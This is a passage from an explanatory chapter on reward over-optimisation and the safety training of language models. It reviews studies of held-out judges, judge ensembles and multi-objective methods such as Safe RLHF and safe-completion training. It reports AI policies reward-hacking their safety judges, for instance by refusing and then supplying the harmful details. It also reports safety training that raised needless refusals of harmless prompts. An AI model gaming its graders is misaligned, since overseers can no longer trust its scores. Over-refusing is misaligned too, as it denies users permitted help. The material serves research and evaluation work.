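Testing with a different judge matters most when the original judge helped train the policy. Training favours the answers that this judge scores highest, including some that it scores too high.

### Why a score can rise while quality falls

Suppose a policy can respond to a harmful request in three ways, and the training judge's score depends too much on how a response begins.

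| Response | Judge's score | True value | Share before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 1 | 1 | 39% |
| Refusal followed by the harmful details | 3 | −2 | 1% |

The next table uses the $e^{r/\beta}$ rule from earlier to find the best policy, with the judge's score as the reward $r$. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker KL penalty.

| Training | Safe alternative | Harmful details | Average judge score | Average true value |
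|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 1% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| $\beta=2$ | 50% | 3% | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| $\beta=1$ | 57% | 11% | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 38% | 54% | 1.99 | −0.69 |

Light training helps because safe alternatives are common at the start and the overrated response is rare. With a weaker penalty, the model mostly gives the overrated response. The judge's average score rises at every step, so a developer who tests with the same judge sees steady improvement. Using more test requests only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated score.

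Researchers call this *over-optimisation* or reward hacking. An early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and optimised policies against weaker reward models. The gold score typically rose at first and then fell, following predictable scaling laws.

### What a held-out judge can show

A *held-out judge* is used to test a model but did not score the model's answers during training, label its training data or help choose which version to keep. If the training judge's score rises while the held-out judge's score falls, the model may well have learned to exploit the training judge, though the two judges might just define safety differently.

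Even if the training judge's score and the held-out judge's score both rise, the policy may be exploiting an error that both judges make. Training removes the harmful answers that the training judge catches, so those that remain are mostly ones it misses. Suppose that, before training, the held-out judge misses 10% of all harmful answers but half of the ones that the training judge misses. Near the end of training, the held-out judge could miss almost half of the remaining harmful answers.

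*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence against harmful requests spread over several turns of a conversation. The defence trains a model to assess the user's intent and write down a decision before it replies. The researchers trained the model with two signals. The *self-verified* signal compares the written decision with what the researchers already know about the conversation, so it needs no judge. The *external* signal is the verdict of HarmBench-13B, a safety classifier, on the final reply.

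Ma and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the main test judge, then rescored the replies on five benchmarks with five more judges. Among models built on Qwen3-8B, the self-verified version came first or second in all 25 combinations of judge and benchmark. The external version fell outside the top two in nine of them, or seven if untrained versions and ties don't count. Among models built on Llama-3.1-8B, both versions were in the top two every time.

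The Qwen3 results on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, look like over-optimisation. HarmBench-13B rated 97.9% of the external version's replies safe, compared with 94.2% for MUSE-D, a rival method. Qwen3Guard, another safety classifier, rated 74.4% of the external version's replies safe, compared with 79.1% for MUSE-D. The paper lists HarmBench-13B among its held-out judges, but that is true only for the self-verified version.

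The external version still ranked ahead of MUSE-D on AdvBench under the other three judges. Five of its poor rankings came from one benchmark of human-written attacks, where it ranked only fourth even under HarmBench-13B, so changing the judge cannot explain its weakness there.

None of the five extra judges measured over-refusal. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the Qwen3 model's rate of needless refusals rose from 7.2% to 26.4% with the self-verified signal and to 16.8% with the external one. Even a large panel of safety judges can miss this problem, because a needless refusal is safe. With the self-verified signal, a model could also have earned full reward on harmful conversations by writing "refuse" and then no reply, so the researchers gave empty replies no reward.

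### Rewarding a judge's probability or its verdict

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent measurement of over-optimisation. Jev is a commercial judge that returns only a probability $p$ that an answer is harmful. Its confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. Developers can accept its confident verdicts and send the others to a more expensive judge. The study sets the confidence threshold at 0.93, so a *confident miss* is a harmful answer to which Jev gives a harm probability of 0.07 or less. Developers using this method would accept that verdict without sending the answer to the more expensive judge.

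The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of harmful, borderline and ordinary prompts. For harmful prompts, the *probability reward* was $1-p$, and the *binary reward* was 1 if $p$ was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For the other prompts, the reward was higher when Jev assigned a lower probability to the answer being a refusal. Two held-out judges, Qwen3Guard and the open OpenAI model gpt-oss-120b, scored the training answers.

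Lee and colleagues separate the amount of harm that Jev passes from its share of all harm:

$$\text{passed harm} = \text{harmful rate} \times \text{share of harmful answers that Jev confidently passes}.$$

In the main Llama run with the probability reward, the share of answers to harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard judged harmful fell from 10.3% to 3.0%. The share of these harmful answers that Jev confidently passed rose from 14.3% to 18.1%, because during training the harm it could detect fell faster than the harm it could not. Passed harm, meaning answers that Qwen3Guard judged harmful but Jev confidently passed, still fell from 1.5% to 0.5% of answers to harmful prompts. It fell in all 11 runs with this type of reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven.

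The binary reward instead raised passed harm from 2.4% to 3.9% in one Llama run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. Yet the success rate of attacks that used HarmBench's requests fell from 28.7% to about 16% in both runs, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have concluded that the model had become safer.

The difference may arise because the training algorithm learns by comparing eight answers to the same prompt. With the binary reward, all eight received the same reward in 92% of cases, so the policy learned nothing from them. The evidence is limited, because the researchers tried the binary reward only on Llama and the rise was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts. The gpt-oss judge's scores showed no significant change on those prompts.

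The table gives the final results for Llama, with two runs for each reward. The AlpacaEval figure is the preference win rate against the starting model on ordinary instructions, as judged by gpt-oss-120b.

| Reward | Successful HarmBench attacks | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.7% | 50% |
| Probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Binary | 16.3%, 16.7% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
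| Probability plus helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 59.4%, 53.2% |

The probability reward made the model safer but much less preferred. The average AlpacaEval answer shrank from 444 tokens (words or parts of words) to 183 in one run and 283 in the other. On ordinary prompts, the reward required only that the model not refuse, so a short, thin answer was enough. More frequent refusals don't explain the drop in preference, because needless refusals on XSTest fell slightly.

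Adding Jev's helpfulness rating to the reward on ordinary and borderline prompts fixed this for Llama. For Qwen2.5, it raised the win rate from below 20% to about 45%, still short of the starting model. The two Qwen2.5 runs refused 70% and 27% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set, up from 18% before training.

### Harmful answers that most judges passed

Before training, Lee and colleagues compared Jev with two open safety classifiers on 267 answers that people had labelled harmful. Jev confidently missed 30. Llama Guard 3 missed 29 when the researchers let it pass the same proportion of uncertain cases to another judge. If the two judges' errors were independent, they would have shared about three misses, but they shared 15. Llama Guard 3 therefore missed 11% of all the harmful answers and half of the ones that Jev missed.

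After training, two annotators labelled 200 answers from the last steps of two Llama runs trained with the probability reward. Ten answers that Jev had confidently passed were harmful in the final labels. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b each caught one, and it was the same one. Qwen3Guard labelled two of the ten unsafe and six more "controversial", but its result can't be compared with the others because the researchers had deliberately included many answers that it flagged.

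The two annotators never agreed that any of the ten answers was harmful. One designated annotator's verdict settled disagreements, and their overall agreement was low (kappa 0.21). The ten may therefore be borderline cases more than obvious dangers that every automated judge missed. The audit also casts doubt on the held-out judge, because only 13.3% of the answers that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged were harmful according to human annotators. The levels of passed harm reported above are probably several times too high, although the direction of change measured with Qwen3Guard may still be right.

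Two held-out judges can also disagree about whether a policy is exploiting the training judge. When the researchers trained Llama against WildGuard, an open safety classifier, passed harm in one run rose from 0.95% to 2.01% as measured by gpt-oss-120b but barely changed as measured by Qwen3Guard. Most of the responses that caused the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied the requested content, like the third response in the worked example. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. No person checked these responses, but the result supports Lee and colleagues' advice to use two held-out judges.

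### A model as its own judge

A judge is least independent when it is the policy being trained. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (Nghiem, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compares self-judging with using an external judge. The researchers trained four small models on synthetic medical requests that ranged from harmless to highly harmful. In each of five cycles, a judge labelled the model's answers as accepting, cautious or refusing, and the researchers used the labels for further training. The same judge then helped them choose which version to keep.

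GPT-4o-mini served as a proxy for human judgement and was not used in the self-evaluation runs. Its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on 200 answers (alpha = 0.81). The table shows how often the final models refused harmless requests or answered them with caution.

| Model | Initial kappa with GPT-4o-mini | Rate according to the model itself | Rate according to GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
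| Llama-3B | 0.59 | 14% | 22% |
| Llama-8B | 0.29 | 74% | 28% |
| Meditron-8B | 0.35 | 41% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0% | 18% |

Llama-3B was the best judge of its own answers. Llama-8B greatly overstated its own caution, so self-evaluation is not always flattering.

The study's headline gain was a 42% rise in the safety score of Meditron, a model with extra medical training, from 0.57 to 0.81 after one cycle. But the share of harmless requests that Meditron refused or hedged also rose, from 17% to 79%. The safety score gives full credit for refusing any harmful request, and about 78% of the test requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would score about 0.78.

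Nghiem and colleagues then used Llama-3B, both as released and fine-tuned to imitate GPT-4o-mini, to judge Meditron and Mistral. In GPT-4o-mini's scoring, the untuned judge cut Meditron's final rate of needless caution from 53% to 21%, but also lowered its safety score from 0.82 to 0.70. The fine-tuned judge raised Mistral's safety score from 0.62 to 0.80, but also raised its needless caution from 18% to 33%. The external judges partly corrected each model's bias but worsened its result on the other measure.

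Fine-tuning did not make Llama-3B a reliable substitute for GPT-4o-mini. It matched 86% of GPT-4o-mini's labels in a separate test, but it estimated the final Meditron's rate of needless caution at 9%, compared with GPT-4o-mini's 46%. Llama-3B had learned from GPT-4o-mini's labels, so one would expect the two to agree more than independent judges do. The gap was already 30 points after the first cycle, so repeated optimisation explains little of it.

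### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also make the training judge harder to exploit by using a *reward-model ensemble*, a group of reward models trained on different samples of data or from different random starting points. They usually average the models' scores, and may subtract a penalty when the models disagree. In the worked example, suppose one of five reward models gives the response with harmful details a score of 3 and the other four give it −2. The average is −1, so training discourages the response. If all five give it 3, the ensemble is as easy to exploit as a single model.

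More generally, if each member's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ members has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With $\rho=0.5$, five members reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of members can reduce it by more than 50%. Members often share a base model, a training method and labellers, so their errors are rarely independent. In a 2024 paper, Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

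Averaging the predictions of several preference models sometimes helps only slightly. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five models to predict which of two answers is better, using separate sets of prompts but the same small base model. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choices in place of human judgements. The individual models matched those choices on 74.1% to 75.2% of comparisons, and their average matched them on 75.7%.

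### Searching for comparisons that split an ensemble

Disagreement within an ensemble can still help developers find its errors. Formenti and colleagues found that their ensemble's average was right for 92.0% of the comparisons with the least disagreement and 59.4% of those with the most. They then trained two policies to produce comparisons that people could label. The *Leader* writes an answer $y$ to a request $x$. The *Follower* sees it and writes a second answer $y'$. Their objective is

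$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x,y,y')\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the Leader, $\omega$ is the Follower and Var is the variance of the five predicted probabilities that $y$ is the better answer. The Follower tries to split the ensemble, and the Leader tries to write answers that make this difficult. KL penalties keep both policies close to their starting points. Economists call a game in which one player moves first and the other responds a *Stackelberg game*.

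The Follower met all the requirements of 35% of prompts on an instruction-following test when both models learned, compared with only 28% when the Leader was fixed. The closeness of the ensemble's average to 50% predicts errors slightly better than variance does, but if it were the training objective, the Follower could maximise it by copying the Leader's answer.

The researchers want to find *adversarial triplets*, each made up of a request and two answers that the ensemble ranks in the wrong order. Let $P^*$ be the true probability that people prefer the first answer and $\bar P$ the ensemble's average prediction. A triplet is adversarial with margin $\varepsilon$ if

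$$\left(P^*-\tfrac12\right)\left(\bar P-\tfrac12\right)<0 \quad\text{and}\quad \left|P^*-\tfrac12\right|>\varepsilon.$$

The first condition requires the ensemble to favour the wrong answer, and the second excludes close cases. For example, a triplet with $P^*=0.85$ and $\bar P=0.40$ is adversarial with a margin of 0.3. $P^*$ is unknown during the search, so the policies search for disagreement instead. In the next table, a comparison is flagged if its variance would rank in the top 10% for the untrained policies. An error is any triplet that is adversarial with $\varepsilon=0$ according to DeepSeek.

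| Share of all comparisons | Untrained policies | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Flagged and an error | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Error, flagged or not | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubled the share of comparisons that were both flagged and wrong. But human labels usually cost more than generating answers, and the result looks weaker when measured by errors found per label. About 30% of the trained policies' flagged comparisons were errors, compared with roughly 44% for the untrained policies. A random selection of the untrained policies' comparisons would contain 34% errors. Some of these errors were probably close calls, but with a margin of 0.3, roughly 26% of the untrained policies' flagged comparisons and 21% of the trained policies' were still errors.

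Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that the judges in an ensemble can agree on a wrong verdict, or disagree when their average is right. Their results suggest that agreement on wrong verdicts is common. About half of the trained policies' errors and 87% of the untrained policies' errors fell below the disagreement threshold, so a search for disagreement would not have flagged them. The researchers have not yet retrained the ensemble on the errors they found, so they don't know whether retraining would make it harder to exploit.

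## Training with separate helpfulness and safety signals

Helpfulness and safety are different qualities, so a developer who trains on both has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for the other. A developer using a reward-model ensemble can average the models' scores without making this decision, because the models all estimate the same quality.

A developer who scores answers separately for helpfulness and safety can train a model to maximise a weighted sum of the two scores, their product, or the helpfulness score subject to a limit on harm. A fourth approach keeps the scores separate and adjusts each training step so that improving one quality does less damage to the other.

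The choice between a sum and a product can reverse the ranking of two answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.30 |
| More balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.36 |

An extra 0.1 of safety always adds 0.1 to the sum, but it adds 0.1 × $H$ to the product, so improving the weaker score raises the product more. The balanced answer would also win under a weighted sum with more than 57% of the weight on safety, or under a rule that safety must be at least 0.5.

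Adding the scores also requires them to be in comparable units, while multiplying them requires each to have a meaningful zero. Adding a constant to every safety score changes no ranking under a sum, but it can under a product. If both safety scores above rise by 1, the products become 1.30 and 0.96, and the fuller answer wins. Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed zero, so multiplying two of them would give arbitrary results.

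People seem to give more consistent labels when they judge helpfulness and safety separately. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) compared separate labels with a single label for overall preference. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on overall preference. A model trained on the overall preferences became much more helpful, but its safety improved far less than that of a model trained on the separate labels.

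### Weighted sums

Developers can combine the helpfulness signal $H$ and the safety signal $S$ into one reward, $(1-v)H+vS$, where $v$ is the weight on safety, and maximise it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Each new weight requires another training run, so comparing several trade-offs takes a lot of compute.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, reduced the cost by extending DPO to weighted sums. Their method, multi-objective DPO, first learns a safety reward $S$ from harmlessness comparisons. It then trains the policy on helpfulness comparisons. As in ordinary DPO, the best policy satisfies

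$$(1-v)H(y)+vS(y)=h(y)+\text{a constant for the request},$$

where $h(y)$ is the DPO term that compares the policy with the reference model. Solving for $H$ and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{h(y_w)-h(y_l)-v\,[S(y_w)-S(y_l)]}{1-v}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the labeller found more helpful.

Suppose the preferred answer, $y_w$, scores 1 higher than $y_l$ on helpfulness but 2 lower on safety, and $v=0.5$. The loss is then lowest on average when $h(y_w)-h(y_l)=0.5\times1-0.5\times2=-0.5$. If $\beta=0.5$ and the policy initially gives the two answers equally often, after training it gives $y_w$ only 27% of the time, so it favours the safer answer even though that answer lost the comparison.

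Zhou and colleagues used multi-objective DPO to train Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, on 10,000 examples from a safety dataset with six different weights. Each model took 4.0 GPU hours to train, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. In a simulation where two existing reward models supplied both the labels and the final scores, multi-objective DPO achieved trade-offs at least as good as those of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusals are easy to find by trial and error.

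For the models trained on real human comparisons, the researchers used GPT-4 to judge harmlessness and an older model, GPT-3.5, to judge helpfulness. They didn't use GPT-4 for both because asking it to rate the helpfulness of answers to harmful requests would have violated its content policy. They instructed GPT-3.5 to ignore any harm.

For each quality, the same judge scored both training methods, so the comparison between them is still fair. The amount of helpfulness gained for each point of harmlessness lost is less certain. If GPT-3.5 made more random errors than GPT-4, those errors would have pulled the helpfulness win rates closer to 50% and made changes in helpfulness look smaller than they were.

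Optimizing a weighted sum can also miss compromises. Suppose a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a refusal scores 0 and 1, and a partial answer scores 0.45 on both. At any weight, either the full answer or the refusal scores at least 0.5, so the partial answer never ranks first. If the two scores are multiplied instead, only the partial answer scores above zero. Lu, Wang and colleagues note that fixed weights provably miss the parts of a Pareto frontier that curve inwards like this, and they propose changing the weights during training.

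If only averages matter, the weighted sum gives the right result here. A policy that gives the full answer half the time and refuses the other half averages 0.5 on both helpfulness and safety, compared with 0.45 for the partial answer. But each of its responses is either useless or dangerous, and few developers would prefer it to a policy that reliably gives the partial answer.

### Adjusting conflicting gradients

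Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. Each step moves against the *gradient* of a loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Separate losses for helpfulness and safety give two gradients, and a step against their weighted average can improve one quality while damaging the other.

In a model with two parameters, the helpfulness loss might have gradient $(1,0)$ and the safety loss gradient $(-2,1)$. With equal weights, the average gradient is $g_0=(-0.5,0.5)$. A step against $g_0$ reduces the safety loss at a rate of 1.5 but increases the helpfulness loss at a rate of 0.5. A step against $(0.07,0.5)$ would reduce both, the safety loss at a rate of about 0.37 and the helpfulness loss at about 0.07.

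Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, use a method called RACO to find such steps. It builds on an existing technique that searches near $g_0$ for the direction with the largest improvement in whichever objective improves least. RACO steps against

$$g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{G}{\|G\|},\qquad G=\sum_i \min(p_i,w_i)\,g_i .$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for objective $i$, $w_i$ is the weight the developer chose for it, $p_i$ is the correction weight found by the search, and $c$ sets the size of the correction. The example above uses $c=0.8$.

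The researchers added the $\min$. Without it, the correction often leaned heavily towards the objective the developer cared about less. If the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the search returns 0.3 and 0.7, clipping lowers the second figure to 0.2, which shifts the mix of gradients in the correction from 30:70 to 60:40.

Chen and colleagues prove that RACO can converge only to points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Training on a plain weighted sum also converges to such points, so the proof does not show that RACO reaches a better final trade-off. Any advantage must come from reaching a better one of these points, or from making more balanced progress before the developer stops training.

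In experiments on four models with about 4 billion parameters each, the researchers compared RACO with a plain weighted DPO loss and a more recent method, AMoPO. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, judged the answers overall. RACO's win rates ranged from 43% to 79%. When helpfulness had 80% of the weight, its win rate was above 50% against both methods on every model. With equal weights, it was below 50% in three of the eight pairings of model and competing method.

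The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, which would give a 95% margin of error of up to about 11 points, so many of these results are compatible with a tie. The best results are also harder to interpret because the judge was instructed to put harmlessness first. A method that drifts back towards safety will do well with this judge even if the developer asked for a model that puts 80% of the weight on helpfulness.

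Separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness help to answer this objection. On these scores, RACO's models generally offered better trade-offs than its rivals' models. When harmlessness had most of the weight, RACO's models were slightly less harmless than the rivals' but much more helpful. However, the scoring models came from the same project as the training data, so they were not fully independent of training.

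### Limiting the average harm

Choosing a weight in advance is awkward because nobody knows how safe the resulting model will be. Safe RLHF (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback) lets the developer choose a limit on harm instead. Dai and colleagues wanted to maximise reward while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero, the boundary between harmless and harmful. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so they limited the average:

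$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C=\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0,$$

where $R$ is the reward, $C$ the cost and $-d$ the highest average cost allowed. The limit was 0 in the first of three rounds of training and −3 in the other two.

The *Lagrangian* method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, called a multiplier:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\big[-\mathbb{E}[R]+\lambda J_C\big].$$

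Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier according to

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,J_C .$$

If the average cost is above the limit, $J_C$ is positive and $\lambda$ rises, so the next policy updates put more weight on safety. Once the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and the updates put more weight on helpfulness again. With the first round's settings ($\alpha=0.01$ and $\lambda=1$ at the start), ten updates at $J_C=5$ raise $\lambda$ to about 1.9 and safety's share of the total weight from 50% to 66%. Ten updates at $J_C=-5$ lower $\lambda$ to only 0.66, so $\lambda$ rises faster when the cost is above the limit than it falls when the cost is the same amount below it.

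Safe RLHF maximises a weighted sum at each point in training, adjusting the weight according to how the model is doing. Dai and colleagues compared it with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Extreme weights improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. They didn't test weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight may exist. Finding it would take further training runs, whereas Safe RLHF adjusts the weight within a single run.

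The three rounds started from Alpaca-7B. From the second round on, the researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. They then fitted Elo ratings to comparisons of the original model and the three trained versions. The table shows the final model's Elo gains over the original and the win rate each gain implies.

| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +245 (80%) | +268 (82%) |
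| People | +364 (89%) | +238 (80%) |

GPT-4's ratings showed a larger gain in harmlessness than in helpfulness, while human ratings showed the reverse. The two sets of ratings nearly agreed on harmlessness and differed mainly on how much helpfulness improved, but both showed substantial gains in each quality. The original model gave harmful answers to 53.1% of the test prompts and was probably well inside the Pareto frontier, which helps explain how both qualities could improve. According to the project's crowdworkers, the final model gave harmful answers to 2.5%.

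A limit on the average cost does not guarantee such a low rate. Suppose 99% of a model's answers have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of +50. The average is −0.99 + 0.50 = −0.49, so the model meets a limit of zero despite rare but severe failures. When the costs are less extreme, a model can fail more often and still meet the limit. If 70% of answers have a cost of −6 and 30% have a cost of +10, the average is −1.2.

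The policy can also meet the limit without fixing any harmful answer. In the first example, the model can give the severe answer up to 2.0% of the time and stay within the limit. If training lowers the cost of the harmless answers from −1 to −2, perhaps by making them blander, the permitted share rises to 3.8%. A stricter limit such as −3 leaves more room for error but can be met in the same way. Developers can check the share of harmful answers separately, as Dai and colleagues did, or train with an objective that focuses on the worst cases.

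### Strict priority and separate limits for each harm

An average over all requests can also hide a high failure rate in one category. If a model fails 0.5% of the time in nine equally common categories of harm and 15.5% of the time in a tenth, its overall failure rate is only 2%. *Context-dependent* weights, which change with the type of request, could give safety more weight in the tenth category without making the model more cautious elsewhere.

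*Cat-DPO* (2026) applies a version of this idea. It gives each category of harm its own safety margin, an extra gap that the loss requires between a preferred answer and a rejected one. This requirement tightens while the model still gives unsafe answers in that category and relaxes once it improves. In tests with two base models and six other methods, *Cat-DPO* improved average helpfulness and harmlessness and narrowed the gap between the best and worst categories. However, the margins depend on the model's record in each category, not on the user's intent, so a fireworks crew and a bomb-maker would still fall into the same category.

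*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, AAAI, 2026) also criticises fixed weights for ignoring context, but replaces them with a strict order of priority. The more harmless of two answers always ranks higher, however much less helpful it is, and helpfulness decides only between equally harmless answers.

Their method needs no human labels. The model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them for harmlessness and helpfulness, and uses the scores to write an improved answer. The researchers keep a prompt only if the improved answer beats all the others on both scores. They also discard prompts with very erratic scores, then turn the remaining answers into ordered pairs for training.

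The training loss weakens the strict priority of harmlessness over helpfulness. It adds the two scores and gives more weight to pairs whose totals differ more. If the chosen answer is two points more harmless and two points less helpful than the rejected one, the totals are equal and the pair gets no weight. The model would learn the priority from pairs in which harmlessness and helpfulness conflict, but the loss gives many of those pairs little or no weight.

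The table shows the scores out of 10 that GPT-4o gave to versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Self-Criticism is another method in which a model learns from its own evaluations. Reward Soups merges models trained for different objectives, here weighted 9:1 in favour of harmlessness.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.62 | 5.23 |
| Self-Criticism | 9.65 | 7.68 |
| Reward Soups (9:1) | 9.90 | 6.17 |
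| SPA | 9.90 | 7.14 |

SPA made the model much more helpful and slightly more harmless. Huang and colleagues rank it above Self-Criticism using weighted averages in which harmlessness counts 5, 10 or 20 times as much as helpfulness. With equal weights, Self-Criticism would lead by 8.67 to 8.52, and SPA would move ahead only if harmlessness counted at least 2.2 times as much. The heavy weights on harmlessness suit the researchers' stated priority, but a developer with a different priority might choose Self-Criticism.

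SPA did not improve helpfulness on every new kind of prompt. On WildGuard, a set of prompts from outside its training data, harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29 but helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26. A simpler variant that used an ordinary DPO loss, without the extra weighting, scored 9.57 for harmlessness and 6.25 for helpfulness. It also scored slightly higher than SPA on both measures on a second set of unfamiliar prompts, so the more complicated loss may not be worth using.

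### Multiplying the two scores

OpenAI multiplied helpfulness and safety scores together in training GPT-5. The method, *safe-completion training*, builds on an earlier method that teaches models to reason about a written content policy before they answer. In the first stage, the model learns from examples to choose among a direct answer, general guidance without operational details, and a refusal that suggests an alternative.

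In the second stage, reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues reward each answer to a safety-related request by

$$r=H\cdot S,$$

with both scores between 0 and 1. An answer that fully complies with the content policy has a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation scores 0, and minor violations fall in between. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal well and offering a safe alternative.

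For the firing-circuit request, full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while a bare refusal might score 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Both would receive a reward of 0. A checklist of questions for a supplier might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and receive a reward of 0.6. Older training, which rewarded a correct decision to comply or refuse, did little to encourage this third kind of response.

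The product has two weaknesses. It gives both a useless refusal and a severe violation a reward of zero, although most developers would consider the violation far worse. It also lets helpfulness make up for some harm. An answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety earns more than the checklist, so the reward does not strictly enforce the content policy unless the safety grader scores even minor violations quite low.

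OpenAI also rewrote part of the content policy. Under the old rules on illicit behaviour, a model had to refuse if a request came too close to asking for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new rules, the decision depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. If a user asks how car thieves work, the model can now give a broad overview of well-known methods, but not instructions.

### Automated tests of safe-completions

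Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models. The models in the *controlled pair* had the same architecture, data outside safety training and amount of safety training, but one learned to refuse and the other learned safe-completions. The *production pair* was o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5, which also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit behaviour, and the rest covered hate, sexual content and sensitive information. An LLM judge graded the answers.

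In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among malicious requests, safety fell slightly on those involving illicit behaviour. Average helpfulness among safe answers rose a little for benign and dual-use requests and by more than one point out of four for malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 for every type of intent, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

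The large gain on malicious requests shows that the model learned to reply as OpenAI wanted, but not necessarily that users find the replies useful. The grading scale ranks bare refusals lowest, so replacing them with advice and alternatives raises the score by design. Training rewarded the same behaviour.

The remaining unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an LLM judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

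The controlled pair is good evidence for the whole training method, but not for the product formula alone. The two models differed in their written examples as well as their rewards, and the researchers did not train a third model with a sum instead of the product.

### The human evaluation

To check the automated results, Yuan and colleagues showed people both models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers independently assessed each pair for safety, helpfulness and balance, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which answer. In the table, safety ratings of 2 or 3 out of 3 count as safe, and the helpfulness figures include only outright wins.

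| Measure | Controlled: refusal | Controlled: safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Average safety rating | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to 33% fewer answers from the safe-completion model than from its controlled counterpart, and to 50% fewer answers from GPT-5 than from o3. In both pairs, they were also much more likely to prefer the safe-completion model when judging the balance between helpfulness and safety.

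The controlled pair helps separate the effect of safety training from the other differences between o3 and GPT-5. The lead in helpfulness is almost the same in both pairs, at 23 and 24 percentage points, so the new safety training could account for nearly all of GPT-5's helpfulness advantage on these prompts. The lead in safety is 3 points in the controlled pair and 5 in the production pair, so GPT-5's other improvements could account for a larger share of its safety advantage.

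The safety gain in the controlled pair is small but probably real. The reported margins of error seem to be calculated as if every rating were independent, although several reviewers rated the same answer. Even if the true standard errors were twice as large as reported, the difference in average ratings would still be about 2.5 standard errors.

The balance result is weaker evidence than it might seem, because reviewers considered most answers from both models safe. In many pairs they had no harm to weigh and could just pick the more helpful answer. A sample limited to pairs in which one answer was more helpful and the other safer would have better tested how people make the trade-off.

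The reviewers worked without OpenAI's content policy, so their verdicts are a useful outside check on the automated grader, which could give a high score to a model that follows rules most people consider wrong. But the reviewers were experienced in office-type work, not necessarily in explosives or hacking. They might have missed a technical detail that makes an answer dangerous, or objected to a detail that anyone could look up.

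### Later tests of GPT-5

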